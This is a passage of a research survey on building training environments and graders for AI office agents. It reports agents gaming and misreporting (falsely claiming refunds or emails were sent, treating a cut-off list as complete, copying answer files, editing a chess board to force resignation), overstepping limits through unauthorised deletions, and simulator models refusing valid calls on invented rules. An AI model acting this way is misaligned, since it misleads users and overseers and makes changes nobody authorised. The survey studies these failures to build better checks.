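Many office tasks also involve several applications. Rescheduling the client meeting requires a calendar, a document and an email, whose contents must be consistent. *BARC-Bench* (2026) therefore builds a "universe" around each organisation, in which a customer's email may refer to a contract in the document store and to a price that colleagues discussed in chat. The universe also includes unrelated records, so the agent has to find the relevant ones.

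In *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), agents use mock versions of Gmail, Slack, Google Calendar, Jira and Shopify. Every task comes with the same 82 tools, although the median task involves only three of the five services. This is a good idea because providing only the tools a task needed would reveal part of the solution.

### Filling the database

An empty mailbox is useless for training, so builders need data. Pandya and colleagues used real public data where they could, including Inside Airbnb listings for their lodging site and 2.55 million real comments for their forum. In *Mage-VL-Cowork*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also filled their website replicas with records from public sources such as Stack Exchange and OpenStreetMap, and used a model to generate missing descriptions and pictures. They labelled the generated material separately from the real facts that their graders rely on, so an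 invented description can't change the right answer.

Real data give an application realistic scale and variety. The forum has about 4 million rows, while the calendar, whose contents Pandya and colleagues had to generate, has 2,200.

Mail and calendars have no comparable public source, mostly because of privacy. The best-known exception is the archive of emails from the energy company Enron. For *EmailBench*, Singh, Uniyal and colleagues (2026) extracted recurring business themes from the archive and generated 65 new messages, along with linked events, contacts and to-do items, without reproducing any original email. This avoids releasing private messages, but 65 messages is a very small inbox. Awadallah and colleagues generated their data from the story of one employee at a small IT firm, whose project threads, calendar invitations and regular collaborators are consistent with one another.

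Some builders buy real correspondence instead. Futurism's *Whale Fall* reports that SimpleClosure, a company that helps start-ups shut down, has launched a service that lets these start-ups sell their Slack archives, emails and code, supposedly after anonymising them. Gizmodo reports that some of these sales have brought in six-figure sums. Such archives contain the long threads and half-finished conversations that generated mailboxes tend to lack.

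But removing names doesn't necessarily protect people, because a former colleague could often recognise someone from the details of a dispute or an illness. The archives also show only how people worked at start-ups that failed, which may be quite different from work at a hospital or a bank.

### Deliberate mess

Generated data tend to be too tidy, so Mehta and colleagues included conflicting timestamps, incomplete records and search tools that cut off their results without warning. In one task, an agent had to find every November order for a product, using a tool that returned at most ten results. GPT-5.2 received exactly ten, going back only to 18 November, and reported them as the full list, though a careful person would have suspected there were more.

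Faults like these are useful only if the real system has them too. An agent that learns to distrust every list of ten results will waste effort in an application that clearly labels incomplete results. Builders should therefore copy faults from the real product, and logs of failed tool calls are a good place to look for them.

Some faults in these environments are accidental. EmailBench records the agent's changes in a separate log but returns the original data when the agent reads a message. An agent that files an email and then checks its work may therefore find the mailbox unchanged, which wouldn't happen in a working mail program. An agent trained in such an environment could learn that checking is pointless, or repeat actions that had already succeeded.

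### Resetting the environment

Resetting a web environment can cause grading errors. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, had a coding agent rebuild 149 real websites, then asked four graduate students to examine a sample. The automatic graders gave the right verdict in only 76% of the cases the students examined. The most common cause of errors was that resetting a site filled its database with new random data. For example, a task might ask for the cheapest apartment in Columbus. If the expected answer came from the original listings, a correct answer based on the new ones could be marked wrong. Recomputing the expected answer after the reset fixed the problem.

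Echoverse avoids it by copying one saved database for each rollout, and Zhang and colleagues likewise restore each site from a read-only original.

Echoverse's fixed date also means that "next Thursday" always refers to the same day. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) mentions that researchers who run their own mail and calendar services can set timestamps to fit the scenario, which real services wouldn't allow.

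A fixed world is less realistic, however, because real calendars change while people are using them. The services in *OSWorld 2.0* can change a task while the agent is working, so an agent might have to notice that a free slot has just been taken. Such a task can still be repeatable if the same change happens at the same point in every rollout.

### What environments cost

Buyers pay for tasks as well as for the replica, which costs roughly $20,000 for a simple website or $300,000 for a good copy of Slack. According to Barber and Denain, most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 each, with rare ones reaching $20,000. Exclusive rights to an environment or task multiply the price by four or five. At $1,000 per task, 300 tasks for the Slack replica would cost as much as the replica. These prices date from around the start of 2026, and coding agents have improved a lot since, so replicas may well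 be cheaper now.

Copying a real product can also bring legal trouble. The Star reports that United Airlines sent a takedown notice to Garg's company over a near-perfect replica of its website that used United's name and logo. Garg removed both and renamed the site "Fly Unified". Robin Feldman, a law professor, said that training on such replicas could violate copyright but that courts might eventually allow it. Pandya and colleagues clone a type of application instead of a particular product. This probably reduces the legal risk, but an agent trained in Echomail still has to adapt to Gmail's interface.

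Building websites automatically costs far less than the market price. Chae and colleagues spent an average of $3.60 and 83.5 minutes on each website, including its tasks. Their results partly support the complaint Barber and Denain heard about buggy websites written by models. The students rated the sites' appearance 4.7 out of 5, but the search function worked only 81% of the time, so a buyer who judged the sites by appearance would have overestimated their quality.

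Buying cheap environments can also waste more money than it saves, because training on a task usually costs more than buying it. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from Mechanize, a company that builds environments, that labs spend around $2,400 on computing for each task. If 14% of tasks were impossible, the share one reviewing model flagged in Agent World Model, a lab spending at that rate would waste an average of $336 per task, which is more than the price of a task at the cheap end of the market.

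## Using language models to simulate tools and users

A developer can also skip building the application and its database, and have a language model make up the responses instead. When the agent calls a tool, a second model reads the tool's description, the interaction so far and the new call, then writes what the real tool might return. The approach goes back to ToolEmu, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023 to look for risky behaviour by agents without giving them real tools.

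With a tool simulator, a developer can add a tool just by describing it, and so can cover thousands of tools, including ones too dangerous or expensive to run. OpenAI uses a simulator when it replays coding sessions to forecast how a model will behave, and researchers use simulated tool responses when they audit models' behavior. The weakness is that nothing keeps the simulator's responses consistent with each other.

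### Inside one simulator

*ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent in a simulated environment covering 50,011 tools from public collections. Three components handle the agent's calls.

Ordinary code first checks that the tool in each call exists, that every required parameter is present and that the values have the right format. If a calendar search has no date, the code returns an error without using a model. The code also injects occasional rate limits and network failures so the agent can practice recovering from them.

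If the call is valid, the environment looks for a matching call in a cache. The cache holds real responses that Yue and colleagues collected and earlier output from the simulator. If the environment finds a match, it returns the stored response. This saves computing, since agents in training often make the same calls.

Otherwise, a model with 14 billion parameters writes the response. Yue and colleagues trained it on the 241,949 pairs of requests and responses that remained after they cleaned a collection of about 747,000. They instruct it to use realistic values and to write fields that don't contradict each other.

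Training in this environment seems to have worked. After the agent had learned from demonstrations, reinforcement learning in the simulator raised its success on ToolBench, a benchmark of tool use, from 31.9% to 49.7%. The agent used the benchmark's own tools during the test. But this is only indirect evidence about the simulator, because Yue and colleagues report no direct comparison of its responses with those of real tools.

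The design also has a serious limitation for office work, because the simulator's prompt contains only the tool's documentation and the current request, with no history. If an agent lists Thursday's events, moves the client meeting to Thursday and then lists Thursday's events again, the second listing is the same call as the first, so the cache would return the old list, without the meeting. Developers do want the same answer twice from a tool that reports football results or exchange rates. Sports, data and finance are among the largest categories in the library, so the limitation probably matters less there than for a calendar.

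### Losing track of the state

Giving the simulator the history helps, but it still has to work out the current state of the application from the transcript and then what the new call changes, and it can get either wrong. For example, it may confirm that it sent the client's email and, five calls later, show an empty sent folder. The agent might reasonably send the email again. Each wrong response also becomes part of the history that the simulator reads next, so errors can build up.

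Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, tested the second job separately. They took 400 tool calls from 167 environments that run as code. For each call, a model received the exact state s before the call, the call itself, and the tool's source code. It had to predict the tool's response, ô, and a list of changes to the stored data, Δ̂. Running the code gave the true response o and the true new state s′. Liu and colleagues then scored two things:

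- **Feedback match** is 1 if ô = o, and 0 otherwise.
- **Config match** is 1 if applying the changes Δ̂ to s gives exactly s′, and 0 otherwise.

The seven models, which included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, got the state right in 32.5% to 42.3% of cases. These scores depend heavily on the share of calls that changed the state. Every model was right at least 99% of the time on calls that changed nothing, such as searches and failed requests, but the best model was right on only 23% of the calls that changed something.

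A larger set, with 100 cases for each number of changes, shows how quickly accuracy falls:

| Changes to the stored data | Correct new state, worst to best model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98–100% |
| 1 | 53–81% |
| 2 | 22–39% |
| 3 | 0–30% |
| 5 | 1–6% |
| 7 | 6–24% |
| 12 | 0–10% |

The bump at seven probably comes from calls that repeat one simple change, such as blocking out a week of dates.

Some of these failures wouldn't matter much in practice. On a call that verified a one-time password, one model identified all five changes but failed because its timestamp was 34 seconds off. But values like this, which nobody can predict without running the code, appeared in only about a quarter of the failures on calls with three or more changes, so strict scoring can't explain most of those failures.

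Other errors would be more damaging. When a call should have added a new record, 68% to 79% of the failed predictions left it out. This kind of omission produces an empty sent folder. Models also invented rules. Four models rejected a call that submitted three valid wildlife sightings, and three of the four wrongly claimed that latitudes were invalid. In another case, a model refused to mark a task as complete because it was "already completed", although the state in its prompt listed the task as in progress.

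The agent often has no way to notice when a simulator updates the data incorrectly, because the confirmation it reads can still be correct. On calls that required three or more changes, four of the models wrote exactly the right response in 50% to 64% of the cases where they got the new state wrong. Liu and colleagues point out that a simulator with clumsier responses may be safer, since its mistakes are easier to catch.

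In the meeting example, the agent has to change the calendar, the plan and the mailbox. If each action changed only one stored value and the simulator's errors were independent, a simulator that was right 81% of the time, the best rate in the table, would get all three changes right about 53% of the time. Real actions usually change more than one value. For example, sending an email adds a message to the sender's folder and another to the recipient's inbox.

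The test was also easier than ordinary simulation because it gave the models the true state and the source code. Most tool simulators have neither, so they would also make errors in reconstructing the state. Stronger models released since then may do better. Extra reasoning did little for these seven, which scored 39.0% to 43.5% overall with it switched on. Liu and colleagues also trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model specifically for simulation. It scored 45.3%, beating all seven larger models without reasoning, but was right only 2% of the time on calls with five changes.

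### Simulated office tools compared with real ones

A language model can instead write a program that imitates the tool and responds to the agent. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *MCP-Persona* for personal applications such as Slack, Instagram and Lark, an office suite with chat and calendars. These applications are hard to use in a shared benchmark because they are tied to individual accounts.

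The researchers first recorded how the real tools behave. People wrote valid calls for each tool and ran them using test accounts. A model then altered these calls to make them invalid, for instance by leaving out a required field or combining contradictory options, and the researchers ran those against the real service too. A model used the recordings and the documentation to write a Python program for each tool. The programs read and update a shared file of users, chats, calendars and events, so a change made by one tool is visible to the others.

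Wang and colleagues tested all 14 simulated Lark tools against 50 recorded interactions, half of them successful and half failed. The simulated tools matched the real ones on whether the call succeeded in 47 cases, compared with 29 for a baseline that relied on documentation alone. The baseline also rejected 13 of the 25 valid calls, often because of constraints that the real tools didn't have. The full method's responses were closer in wording to the real ones, scoring 0.74 on a standard 0-to-1 measure of overlap, while the baseline's scored 0.23.

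This is good evidence that documentation isn't enough and that recordings of real behaviour help a lot, but weaker evidence that the simulated tools are accurate enough for long tasks. Fifty interactions is fewer than four per tool, and sampling error alone means the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 84% to 98%. Wang and colleagues restored the correct state before every comparison, so errors could not build up from one call to the next. They also compared only the responses, not the data each call left behind, which is where the models in EnvSimBench did worst.

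### What agents learn from invented responses

Despite these errors, agents can learn a good deal from simulators. The best-known example is DreamGym, which Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*. Its simulator reads the interaction history, the agent's task and several similar interactions retrieved from a store. It reasons step by step about the effect of the agent's action, then writes the next state and labels whether the agent has succeeded. The store starts with recordings from real environments and grows during training. To save effort, the simulator describes a web page as a short list of its useful elements, without the underlying code.

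On WebArena, the set of hosted websites from 2023, agents trained this way beat all the methods Chen and colleagues compared them with by over 30%. In environments where ordinary reinforcement learning is possible but resource-intensive, training entirely on simulated interactions worked as well as training in the actual environment with two standard methods, GRPO and PPO. Starting in the simulator and finishing in the actual environment gave an improvement of more than 40% over training only in the actual environment, while using less than a tenth as much data from it.

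These results show transfer from invented responses to running software, but that software was itself a benchmark. WebArena's sites are copies, so the results don't establish how well the agents would do on live websites. The simulator had also learned from recordings of agents in the target environments. Chen and colleagues could use public recordings for WebArena, but a company with its own internal booking system would have to collect them.

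*CompoWorld* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen-AgentWorld simulates responses in seven domains and that its evaluation compares them with real interactions. The paper also reports that agents improved on later tests after training on simulated responses.

Simulated tools can return wrong answers and still be useful for training. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, give the example of a weather tool. It hardly matters whether the simulator reports the actual weather in Seattle, because the agent still has to choose the right tool, pass the right city and date, and read the result correctly. In their system, a single model with 8 billion parameters writes the tasks, plays the user, simulates the tools and grades the outcome. Training in this system raised a base model of the same size from 0% to 7.9% on a benchmark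 of multi-turn tool use, while none of the other methods they tried on it reached 1%.

Tang and colleagues' argument is convincing for looking things up, but as they say, it requires consistent feedback. An agent can learn to query a weather tool from made-up weather, but to learn to check a calendar after moving a meeting, it needs the calendar to reflect the move. Their main training tasks called for only one to three tool calls, so inconsistency had little chance to do harm. A success rate of 7.9% also still means failing more than nine tasks in ten.

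### Letting code handle most of the tools

A mixed design keeps the state in ordinary code and uses a model only where code is impractical. Yang and colleagues built 448 services this way, with 10,130 tools in total. For each service, a coding agent defined the kinds of records to store, such as calendar events with a title, start and end, and then wrote the tools that read and change them. The agent tested and repaired its own code. A separate agent then wrote harder tests from the tools' specifications, and tools that failed did not go into the set of coded tools.

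Code could not reproduce some tools well, usually because they depended on an outside service, a specialised program or another AI model. A language model simulates these tools, which made up 7.1% of the total. It receives the service's current state and the agent's call, then predicts the response and the change to the state. The same code that checks the other tools' updates checks the predicted change and saves it for later calls to read.

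Saving the update fixes the empty sent folder, as long as the model predicts the update correctly. A message that a simulated tool adds to the folder is still there when a coded tool lists the folder later. The check can catch an update with a missing date or an unknown field, but not a well-formed mistake, such as moving a meeting to Friday instead of Thursday.

About 10% of the training samples used at least one simulated tool, which limits the damage from simulation errors but doesn't show how common they are. Yang and colleagues inspected some environments by hand and found that they generally behaved as intended, but they judged quality mainly by how much agents improved after training. That measure can't separate the effect of the samples with simulated tools from the effect of the rest. Still, the design is a sensible compromise, because dropping the simulated tools would also have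 removed every workflow that depended on them.

### Simulated users

Agents often need to talk to someone during a task, and a language model can simulate that person too. Tang and colleagues give their simulated user a personality and a goal. The user can be an expert, a beginner or a novice, and the opening request can be clear, somewhat ambiguous or highly ambiguous. The simulated user answers the agent's questions and ends the conversation when it considers the task finished.

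This simulated user's prompt lists the tools available to the agent, whereas most real users haven't read the tools' specifications. The simulated user may therefore word its requests in the tools' own terms, which makes the agent's job easier. In Turing's calendar test, agents succeeded about twice as often when the request included the calendar's identifier.

Wang and colleagues dealt with a similar problem when generating tasks for *MCP-Persona* by removing details that people normally leave out, such as a colleague's user ID, as long as the agent could find them in the application. One task was to tell a supervisor, Song Ke, that the user was ill and needed leave. The request didn't say which application to use. The supervisor's ID was in Lark, but the agent used a different application and sent the message to a recipient it had made up. A simulated user that supplied the ID would have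 hidden this failure.

The mix of simulated users can also be unrealistic. Tang and colleagues tie the type of user to training difficulty, and novices appear only at level 100 on a scale of 1 to 100, although they might be most of a real product's customers. That may be reasonable for teaching an agent gradually, but a test should have the same mix of users as the deployed product. Developers should also compare simulated conversations with logged ones, for example on how often users give incomplete answers, change their minds or leave before the task is finished.

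### When simulation is enough

The main consideration in choosing to simulate a tool is whether later steps depend on what earlier calls changed. If an agent only looks things up, a simulator with a cache is usually good enough, and it can cover far more tools than anyone would want to build. Simulation is also useful when first searching for dangerous behaviour. If an agent tries to empty a simulated bank account, the developer has something to investigate even if the bank's error messages are wrong.

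Environments with mail, calendars or shared documents need executable software, or at least a real database behind the simulator, because their tasks consist largely of making changes that the agent must be able to check. Graders need the database too, because without it they can use only the transcript.

A simulator also needs to be more accurate for testing an agent than for training one. A developer can train an agent in a rough simulator and then check in real software whether the training helped. When the simulator is the test, its mistakes distort the score. The Lark tools simulated from documentation alone would have rejected about half of an agent's valid calls.

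Cost used to be the strongest argument for simulation, but that argument is now weaker for office software because, as Agent World Model showed, a language model can generate coded environments with databases very cheaply. A simulator is cheap to set up but must run a model for every response that isn't cached. Tang and colleagues used four of their eight graphics processors for simulation and grading. If an agent will use a calendar thousands of times, a coded calendar is likely to be both cheaper and more consistent than a simulated one, even if the code is slightly buggy.

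## Grading what the agent did

After each rollout, a grader decides whether the agent did the task. There are three main kinds of grader. A state comparison checks what changed in the application's database. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually written by an expert, that the agent's answer or finished document should meet. A model judge is a language model that reads the transcript of the agent's actions and decides whether the agent succeeded. These overlap, since a language model usually applies the rubric and sometimes makes the state comparison too.

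In one flawed attempt at the meeting request, the agent moves the meeting and corrects the plan, but tells the user it emailed the client when it didn't. In another, it does all three jobs properly but also deletes an old budget from the shared folder.

| Grader | Claims an email it never sent | Sends the email but deletes a file |
|---|---|---|
| State comparison that allows extra changes | Fails, because the database has no new message | Passes |
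| State comparison that forbids extra changes | Fails | Fails |
| Rubric applied to the agent's final message | Passes, if the message gives the right details | Passes, unless the agent mentions the deletion |
| Model judging the transcript | Should fail, but the confident claim may mislead the judge | Fails only if the judge looks for side effects |

A state comparison cannot show whether the agent read a colleague's private messages or whether its final message to the user was true. If the agent deletes a file and then restores it, the comparison may show no difference. A rubric can cover tone and judgement, but only in the material the grader receives. The transcript holds the most evidence, but the grader may have to search hundreds of steps to find it.

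Some builders combine grading methods. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business workflows. Its grader compares databases and also rejects duplicate records and changes to unrelated records. In 30 cases, it also uses a rubric to check the final response for required content.

### Echoverse's rules for reading and writing

Pandya and colleagues divide Echoverse's tasks into three kinds:

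| Kind of task | Invented example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read | "When is the client meeting?" | The agent's answer must mean the same as a reference answer taken from the database |
| Write | "Move the client meeting to Thursday at three" | The changes to the database must include the reference change |
| Read and write | "Move the meeting to the first free hour on Thursday and tell me the time" | The agent gets the lower of its read and write scores |

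The agent's grade is the lower of two scores, each 0 or 1. If the agent moves the meeting to three o'clock but tells the user it is at two, it gets 0. For write tasks, the score depends on what changed as well as the final state, so an agent gets no credit for something that was already true when it started.

A language model compares the agent's result with the reference, because an exact match would reject an answer of $288 when the database has $287.62. The model receives the task's goal, the reference, and either the agent's answer or the list of database changes. It doesn't receive the transcript or screenshots. For write tasks, it also doesn't receive the agent's closing message, so an agent can't pass just by claiming to have sent an email.

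The instructions have gaps. They reserve a 1 for rollouts with all the required changes and a 0 for those with none or with completely wrong ones, so an agent that corrects only one of the plan's two dates fits neither description. For read tasks, the judge receives no list of changes, so an agent could delete a file while looking up the meeting time and still pass.

### Why extra changes matter for safety

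Echoverse also allows extra changes in write tasks. Pandya and colleagues give the example of an agent that stars an email while marking it as read, which hardly anyone would mind, but the same rule also passes the agent that deleted the budget.

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, take the opposite approach with replicas of Slack, Google Calendar, the file service Box and the project tracker Linear. Let R be the changes a task requires and Δ the changes the agent made. Echoverse's rule is roughly

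R ⊆ Δ,

meaning that every required change is among those the agent made. Agent-Diff adds the condition

Δ ⊆ R ∪ I,

where I contains changes the grader ignores, such as automatic timestamps. The deleted budget is in Δ but in neither R nor I, so the agent fails.

The strict rule takes more work because the task writer has to anticipate every harmless change. Otherwise the grader might fail an agent for saving a draft before sending it. But the tolerant rule lets unauthorised changes pass, and these are common. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, each with an explicit list of permitted changes. Among runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% also made a change the user hadn't authorised.

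That figure includes ambiguous requests, such as one to forward an email when two messages fit the description. The agent is supposed to ask first, but the benchmark counts the goal as met whatever the agent does. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs still made unauthorised changes, which is a fairer estimate of what a tolerant grader would miss.

Tolerating unauthorised changes can also hide differences between models. DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal in 87.6% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 88.1%, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. People don't always agree about what a request permits, though. Three annotators reviewed a sample of changes and reached a clear majority on 78 of them, and the majority agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those.

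In training, a grader that tolerates unrequested changes gives the agent no reason to avoid harmful ones, and can even reward them. If Thursday afternoon is full, for example, an agent can easily free a slot for a new appointment by deleting somebody else's. Echoverse's grader already receives the full list of changes for write tasks, so a stricter rule would mainly need a list of harmless exceptions. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), also mostly from Microsoft Research, treats unrequested side effects as almost always a failure. Graders for agents that can delete things or contact people should do the same.

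### Corecraft's rubric: partial credit and passing

Many customer support tasks end in an explanation or a recommendation, which a database comparison can't assess. In Corecraft, the simulated computer parts shop, experts write several criteria for each task, and a language model checks the agent's final response against them. For example, one criterion is that the response should say a power supply is too weak for the customer's graphics card.

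Mehta and colleagues use these criteria in two ways. The reward for training is the share of criteria met:

r = (number of criteria met) / (number of criteria).

To pass the task, however, an agent must meet all of them. Suppose two agents each attempt four tasks with eight criteria per task:

| | Criteria met on each task | Average reward | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 0.875 | 0% |
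| Agent B | 8, 8, 2, 2 | 0.625 | 50% |

Agent A earns more reward but never finishes a task. Partial credit is useful in training because a near miss scores higher than a hopeless attempt, whereas pass-or-fail grading would give both a zero. The pass rule is closer to what a customer needs, and it is also hard to meet. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the main evaluation, passed 30.8% of the tasks.

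When a score is an average, one fatal error may barely lower it. Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Graders?*, tested this at Scale AI, a company that sells training data. They took correct documents from 38 office tasks and corrupted the most important number in each. None of the 38 automatic checkers failed the corrupted document. Twenty-five still gave full marks, and the other 13 lowered the score by between 0.4% and 10.7%. All 38 had given the correct documents full marks, so testing them only on good work would not have revealed the problem.

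Shi and colleagues recommend keeping partial credit but adding hard requirements, so that a document with a wrong headline number fails outright. For the meeting request, an agent that emails the wrong client should probably score zero, however well it edited the plan.

### How confident claims mislead model judges

Agents often claim success when they have failed. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 rollouts from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. In nearly half of the failed airline and retail rollouts, the agent falsely claimed to have completed an action. In a typical case, it said a refund had gone through when the database had no record of it.

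Model judges were bad at catching agents' false claims of success. Advani tested five judge models with several prompts, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfectly separating false successes from true ones. None scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. They tended to treat confident closing language as evidence that the agent had finished.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, got a much better result in a simpler setting. He inserted single faults into correct runs at a simulated support desk. A judge that received only the request and the final reply could not detect faults that left the reply unchanged. When told to check each step, the same model caught all of those faults and flagged none of 100 clean runs. Real failures are messier than single inserted faults, which may explain why step-by-step instructions did not solve the problem for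 Advani's judges.

Careful design helps with long browser sessions too. Rosset and colleagues built a judge called the Universal Verifier, which writes its rubric before it receives the transcript, so that it can't tailor the criteria to what the agent did. It then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, and makes a separate check for side effects. The researchers compared it with two earlier judges on two sets of rollouts that people had labelled:

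| Judge | Failed rollouts it passed | Successful rollouts it failed |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | 45% and 60% | 24% and 12% |
| WebJudge | 22% and 40% | 33% and 12% |
| Universal Verifier | 1% and 8% | 32% and 31% |

The new judge rarely passes a failed attempt, but it rejects nearly a third of successful ones. Its verdicts matched people's about as well as people's verdicts matched each other, so part of the remaining error probably comes from tasks where success is debatable.

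A judge's accuracy also depends on which agent it grades. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found that model judges mistake more failures for successes when grading stronger agents, whose failures are the most convincing. If a company keeps the same judge while its agent improves, some of the measured improvement may come from the judge's errors.

### False passes, false failures and benchmark audits

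A false pass is a failed rollout that the grader accepts, and a false failure is a successful one that it rejects. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) defines a rate for each. The false pass rate, a, is the chance that the grader accepts a rollout given that the agent failed. The false failure rate, b, is the chance that it rejects one given that the agent succeeded. If the agent's true success rate is p, the measured rate is

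p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

If an agent succeeds on 30% of tasks, and the grader wrongly fails 10% of the successes and wrongly passes 10% of the failures, the measured success rate is 27% + 7% = 34%. The score is only four points too high, but about a fifth of the passes are false.

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 rollouts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. They judged 15.3% of these verdicts wrong. In 10.7% of the rollouts the grader had rejected valid work, and in another 4.7% the task was broken.

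| Benchmark | Failures audited | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 21.7% |

One OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data. The problems in AssistantBench, which uses the live web, were mostly dead search engines and tests meant to block bots. WorkArena, which checks database records, had no wrong verdicts in the sample.

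If the 10.7% rate applied to a benchmark on which an agent scored 60%, correcting the false failures would add about four points. But the samples are small, and the overall figure could plausibly be from 10% to 22%. The audit also covered only failures, so the true scores could be lower if the graders accepted a lot of bad work.

There is some evidence that the choice of grader can greatly change an agent's score. WebVoyager's own judge gave an agent based on GPT-5 a success rate of 90.6%, while the Universal Verifier gave the same agent 71.0%. The true rate is probably somewhere in between, because the Universal Verifier rejects a lot of good work. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) collects several other audits that found large effects. In one, additional test cases changed 41% of the leaderboard for one version of SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, and 24% for another.

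Database comparisons can also produce wrong grades. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose grader resets the database and replays the reference solution to get the right answer, but never restores the agent's version. A harness that graded the session afterwards therefore checked the reference solution's database instead of the agent's, and could pass an agent that had failed.

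### Why grader errors cost more in training

A false pass slightly raises a test score, but in training it also makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever earned it. Suppose honest attempts at a task succeed 20% of the time, while a shortcut that does no real work always passes. If the agent tries the shortcut in 2% of attempts, the false passes add two percentage points to its test score.

Now suppose, as a simplified picture of training, that the agent's next round of attempts has the same mix of honest work and shortcuts as the attempts that just passed. Shortcuts make up 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.2), or about 9%, of the passes. The shortcut's share of attempts then grows like this:

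| Round | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts using the shortcut | 2% | 9% | 34% | 72% | 93% |

Real training moves in smaller steps but in the same direction. The measured score also approaches 100%, so the developer might think training is going very well. Amazon AGI Lab warns that if the grader is wrong, the training algorithm "will optimize for that noise".

Random errors are much less harmful. Rad, Filom and colleagues analysed them in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) using J, the rate at which a grader passes good work minus the rate at which it passes bad work. They predicted that errors mainly slow learning when J is above zero, but that training makes the model worse when J is below zero. Their experiments on programming tasks matched this prediction.

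*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a similar tolerance for grading errors. The model's best average score on unit tests was 0.892 when both of the verifier's error rates were 5%, and 0.869 when both were 30%. It fell to 0.781 when both were 50%, which makes the verdicts random.

But these experiments added errors at random, so the model could not learn which bad answers would pass. Graders for agents usually make consistent mistakes, which an agent can learn to exploit. A grader that wrongly passes 5% of failures, all of them rollouts that end with "I've emailed the client", could be worse to train on than one that passes a random 30% of them.

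### How reward hacking arises

Reward hacking is earning a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. An agent can do this without intending to cheat. The grader checks for something that usually accompanies success, the agent happens to find a way to produce it without succeeding, and training reinforces that behavior. For example, if the grader for the meeting request checks only that the client received a message containing the word "Thursday", a one-word email will pass.

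Echoverse's rule for read tasks may have a similar weakness. It accepts an answer with unnecessary information, as long as the correct answer is included. A judge that applied the rule literally would pass an agent that answered "When is the client meeting?" by listing every hour of the day.

Shi and colleagues report that some weak graders award over 80% for a blank template or an unedited original file. They also report that an agent told to beat a chess program edited the position on the board until the program resigned. Another agent, which had to write two financial risk reports, found the file of expected answers and copied them word for word.

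Barber and Denain's interviewees for Epoch AI consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. One researcher said a model might search for a published solution, or look at later versions of the code it is supposed to fix. Another said that a high reward "must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked". A founder of an environment company said that checking for this takes "many many iterations". Preventing reward hacking remained a top priority even though models had improved in this respect over the previous year.

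Builders can find some of these loopholes before training by giving the grader deliberately bad work. For the meeting request, they could submit a rollout that does nothing, one that emails the wrong client and one that empties the calendar, and check that all three fail. Shi and colleagues also advise checking separately whether a grader is exploitable and whether an agent exploited it. An agent can get full marks from a weak grader after doing honest work, so only the transcript can show whether it cheated.

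## Training agents in environments and what carries over

Developers usually train an agent in two stages. They first have it imitate a stronger model's successful rollouts, then let it attempt tasks itself and adjust it towards whatever worked. Both stages tend to raise scores in the environments used for training. It is less clear how much of the gain carries over to other applications, and whether a more realistic environment increases that share.

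### Imitating successful rollouts

Pandya and colleagues had GPT-5.4 attempt the tasks in Echoverse's twelve worlds and kept only the 21,009 rollouts that passed the grader. They then trained a 9-billion-parameter model on these rollouts. Training makes the smaller model more likely to take the action GPT-5.4 took at each step, given the same task and screen.

Average success rose from 36.5% to 67.1% over fourteen test sets, one for each of the ten full applications and two for each of the two worlds that drill a single control. Some of the results were:

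| Test set | Before | After imitation | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echomail | 64.2% | 81.1% | 74.5% |
| Echocalendar | 13.6% | 66.9% | 78.1% |
| Echochat | 8.6% | 46.7% | 76.2% |
| Date pickers in unfamiliar designs | 34.0% | 52.0% | 94.7% |
| Average of all fourteen | 36.5% | 67.1% | 80.7% |

The small model beat its teacher on email, perhaps because it was not trained on the teacher's failures. But twelve of the fourteen test sets use applications or control designs from the training worlds, so the average score mostly measures how well the model learned those applications and designs. On date pickers in unfamiliar designs, it scored far below GPT-5.4.

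Imitation is also limited because a rollout in which everything goes right contains no example of noticing a mistake and undoing it. Pandya and colleagues argue that keeping the failed rollouts wouldn't help much, because they would show the teacher's mistakes, and the small model makes different ones. It misreads controls that are plainly visible, keeps clicking on something that never responds, or stops early on a page it hasn't understood. It has to make its own attempts to get practice at recovering from these mistakes.

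### Comparing attempts at the same task

The second stage is reinforcement learning. Many recent systems use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. If the agent makes G attempts and attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is the reward minus the group's average:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (1/G) Σ rⱼ.

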